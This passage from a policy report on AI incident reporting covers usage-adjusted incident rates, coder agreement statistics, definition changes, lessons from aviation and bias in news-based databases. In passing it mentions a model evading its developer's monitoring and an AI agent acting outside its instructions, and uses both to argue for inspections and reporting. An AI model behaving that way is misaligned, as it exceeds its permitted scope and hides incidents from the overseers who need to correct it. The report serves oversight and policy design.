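Even a correct count would not show whether chatbots had become more dangerous, because many more people were using them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot.

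The data on driverless cars are better because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. A reporting law for other AI systems would be much more useful if it also required companies to report how much people use them.

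### How consistently people classify incidents

If two trained people read the same report and choose different categories, a trend may only reflect who did the coding. Researchers usually measure consistency with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative ones.

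Besides the two studies already described, two other papers report small tests. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) classified security incidents, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified failures of measurement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), by contrast, engineers classified breakdowns in services they ran themselves.

| Study | What people classified | Sample | Agreement |
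|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 incidents | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Primary cause | 150 incidents | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Possible worst-case harm | 150 incidents | κ = 0.58 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a report matched a question about driverless-car crashes | 3 people | Average κ = 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a report matched a question about chatbots | 4 people | Average κ = 0.68 |
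| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security incidents, with open-ended labels | 5 incidents, 3 people | Average overlap of 0.71 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Six types of failure | 20 incidents, 2 people | κ = 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Four technical causes | 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |

The perfect score is weak evidence. One of the two people had invented the categories, the other was an engineer whose work the paper cites, and 20 agreements out of 20 are consistent with a disagreement rate as high as about 14%. The engineers' score of 0.89 is more informative. They had four categories, a rulebook refined in a pilot, and direct knowledge of the systems. People who work from news stories have much less information, and they do worst on causes and on harm that might have happened. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings on causes provisional.

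Modest error rates distort rare categories the most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incidents involve an AI agent acting outside its instructions. If coders recognise 90% of these and wrongly add 5% of the other 900, they will report 135 incidents (90 + 45), a third of which don't belong in the category.

Language models could do the coding more cheaply. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, a model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though the test was too small to be conclusive. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that already uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database under five sets of categories. Its staff could reclassify the whole collection quickly, which human editors have never done. By 2024 editors had applied one of the database's two main classification schemes to 214 incidents and the other to 188,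 out of more than 750. But if MIT replaced the model, the new one might classify incidents differently, so staff would have to run it on the old records too.

### When the definition changes

Suppose a database records 100 incidents in its first year, counting only those that caused actual harm. In the second year its editors also include near misses, and they record 150. Newspapers report a 50% rise. The editors then apply the old definition to the 150 and find that 110 involved actual harm and 40 were near misses, so the comparable rise is 10%.

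| Definition | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old in year 1, new in year 2 | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Old in both years | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| New in both years, if editors kept the rejected reports | 136 | 150 | +10% |

Recoding the second year under the narrower definition is easy because the wider one includes everything the narrower one did, but editors can recode the first year under the wider definition only if they kept the reports they rejected. In the example they did, and 36 of those reports were near misses. If they had deleted them, nobody could have worked out the figure of 136 later. It is therefore safer to collect reports under a broad definition and publish under a narrow one.

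Incident counts under either definition do not measure danger by themselves, because they do not account for how much AI is used. If use of AI grew by 30% between the two years, incidents of actual harm per use fell by about 15%.

### What lasted in aviation

The best-known model for this kind of system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration first collected the reports, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA cannot suspend licences, and it removes names before it adds a report to the database.

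The FAA also generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, although this immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The agency has adjusted the terms over the years but kept the immunity. Reporters still describe events in their own words alongside the fixed fields, so analysts can search old narratives for hazards that had no category when the reports were written.

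These choices lasted because none depended on a particular aircraft or a theory of what causes accidents. An AI incident reporting system could also accept free-text reports and send them to a neutral body with no power to punish. California and New York have instead chosen government departments to receive reports, though California keeps them confidential.

Immunity is harder to copy from aviation. It protects a pilot who fears losing a licence, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear the employer, and a regulator's promise does not prevent dismissal. Extending immunity to the company would be a much larger concession, since it might excuse a developer that knowingly released a dangerous product. Confidentiality is also weaker because so few companies train the most advanced models that readers may guess which one a report concerns.

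Aviation regulators know how many flights take place, and independent investigators can recover flight recorders after a crash, whereas an AI developer usually holds the only logs and can change the model the day after an incident. Even in aviation, voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots don't report. The reports are useful mainly for discovering hazards, and an AI incident database could be used for that long before its totals were meaningful.

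*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other fields and favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones, including reports from the public. This combination suits AI because the person who notices a harm often has no connection with the developer.

### Biased news and reluctant companies

A collection built from news articles over-represents sudden, shocking events in English-speaking countries. A credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in certain postcodes outside those countries may never appear in it. Sexualised depiction was the largest group of harms to individual children in the study by Jiao and colleagues, but they warn against concluding that it is more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot, which develops privately and rarely makes news.

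Editors can introduce patterns too. A batch of incidents added in the summer of 2026 contained a cluster from Kosovo, which Atherton attributes to how the editors searched. By the time of the study by Mengesha and colleagues, just 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database.

Editors can reduce the problem by recording how they found each report, so that analysts can exclude those found through special searches. Analysts can also treat the total as a minimum rather than an estimate. A stable bias distorts comparisons between years less, but press interest in AI is not stable. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention.

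Mandatory reports should fill some of these gaps, but companies may write them defensively. According to a presentation published by NIST, safety data can also become evidence in product liability cases. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep reports short and vague. California's and New York's laws may also produce very few reports, because they cover only the few developers above a compute threshold, and mostly extreme events.

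The crash reports for driverless cars suggest that mandatory reporting can work when the rules specify what to report. Companies must report specified crashes if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and police, passengers or other drivers would often expose a company that failed to report. But if a model evades its developer's monitoring, nobody outside the company may find out. For incidents like that, a law needs to provide for inspections of the company's logs and protect employees who report, as well as require the company to file reports.

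Regulators can partly estimate how many incidents are missing from a database by comparing independent lists, a method used in epidemiology. Suppose developers report 40 incidents of one kind, journalists find 60, and 12 appear on both lists. Journalists found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the true total is 60/0.3, or 200, although the two lists together contain only 88. The estimate will be too low if dramatic incidents tend to reach both lists, which is likely. Even so, a minister could see from it that the 40 reports are not the whole problem. Staff must match cases across the lists, so developers' confidential reports must contain enough detail to identify each incident.

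### Shared forms and old categories

A common form makes reports comparable across countries, but it can also preserve a poor set of categories. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" on that list. Replacing the list breaks comparisons with earlier years, so countries will be more reluctant to improve a form as more of them use it.

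Versioned schemas reduce this problem. Editors note which edition of the categories they used for each record, and the agency publishes rules for translating between editions. When it introduces a new edition, it codes a sample of incidents under both, so that readers can tell whether a trend reflects a change in the incidents or in the categories. The agency can also keep several sets of categories at once, as the AI Incident Database does, because a lawyer interested in harm and an engineer interested in causes need different ones. Legal definitions are less flexible, since a company has to know whether it must report.

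In one of the database's classification schemes, editors also store the passage that supports each label and their reasons for choosing it, and they mark whether the fact is "known" or only "potential". A later editor can then correct a doubtful label without repeating the whole investigation.

If a form has no question about which version of a model was running, and the company does not mention it, staff cannot recover that information later from the retained text. Agreeing on a few basic facts to collect is therefore more urgent than agreeing on categories. Those facts also need clear definitions. The Commission's draft form has a field for an incident's end date but does not define the term, so one company may give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. Adding a sentence of guidance now would prevent that confusion. Otherwise, in five years, staff would have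 to ask every company what it had meant.
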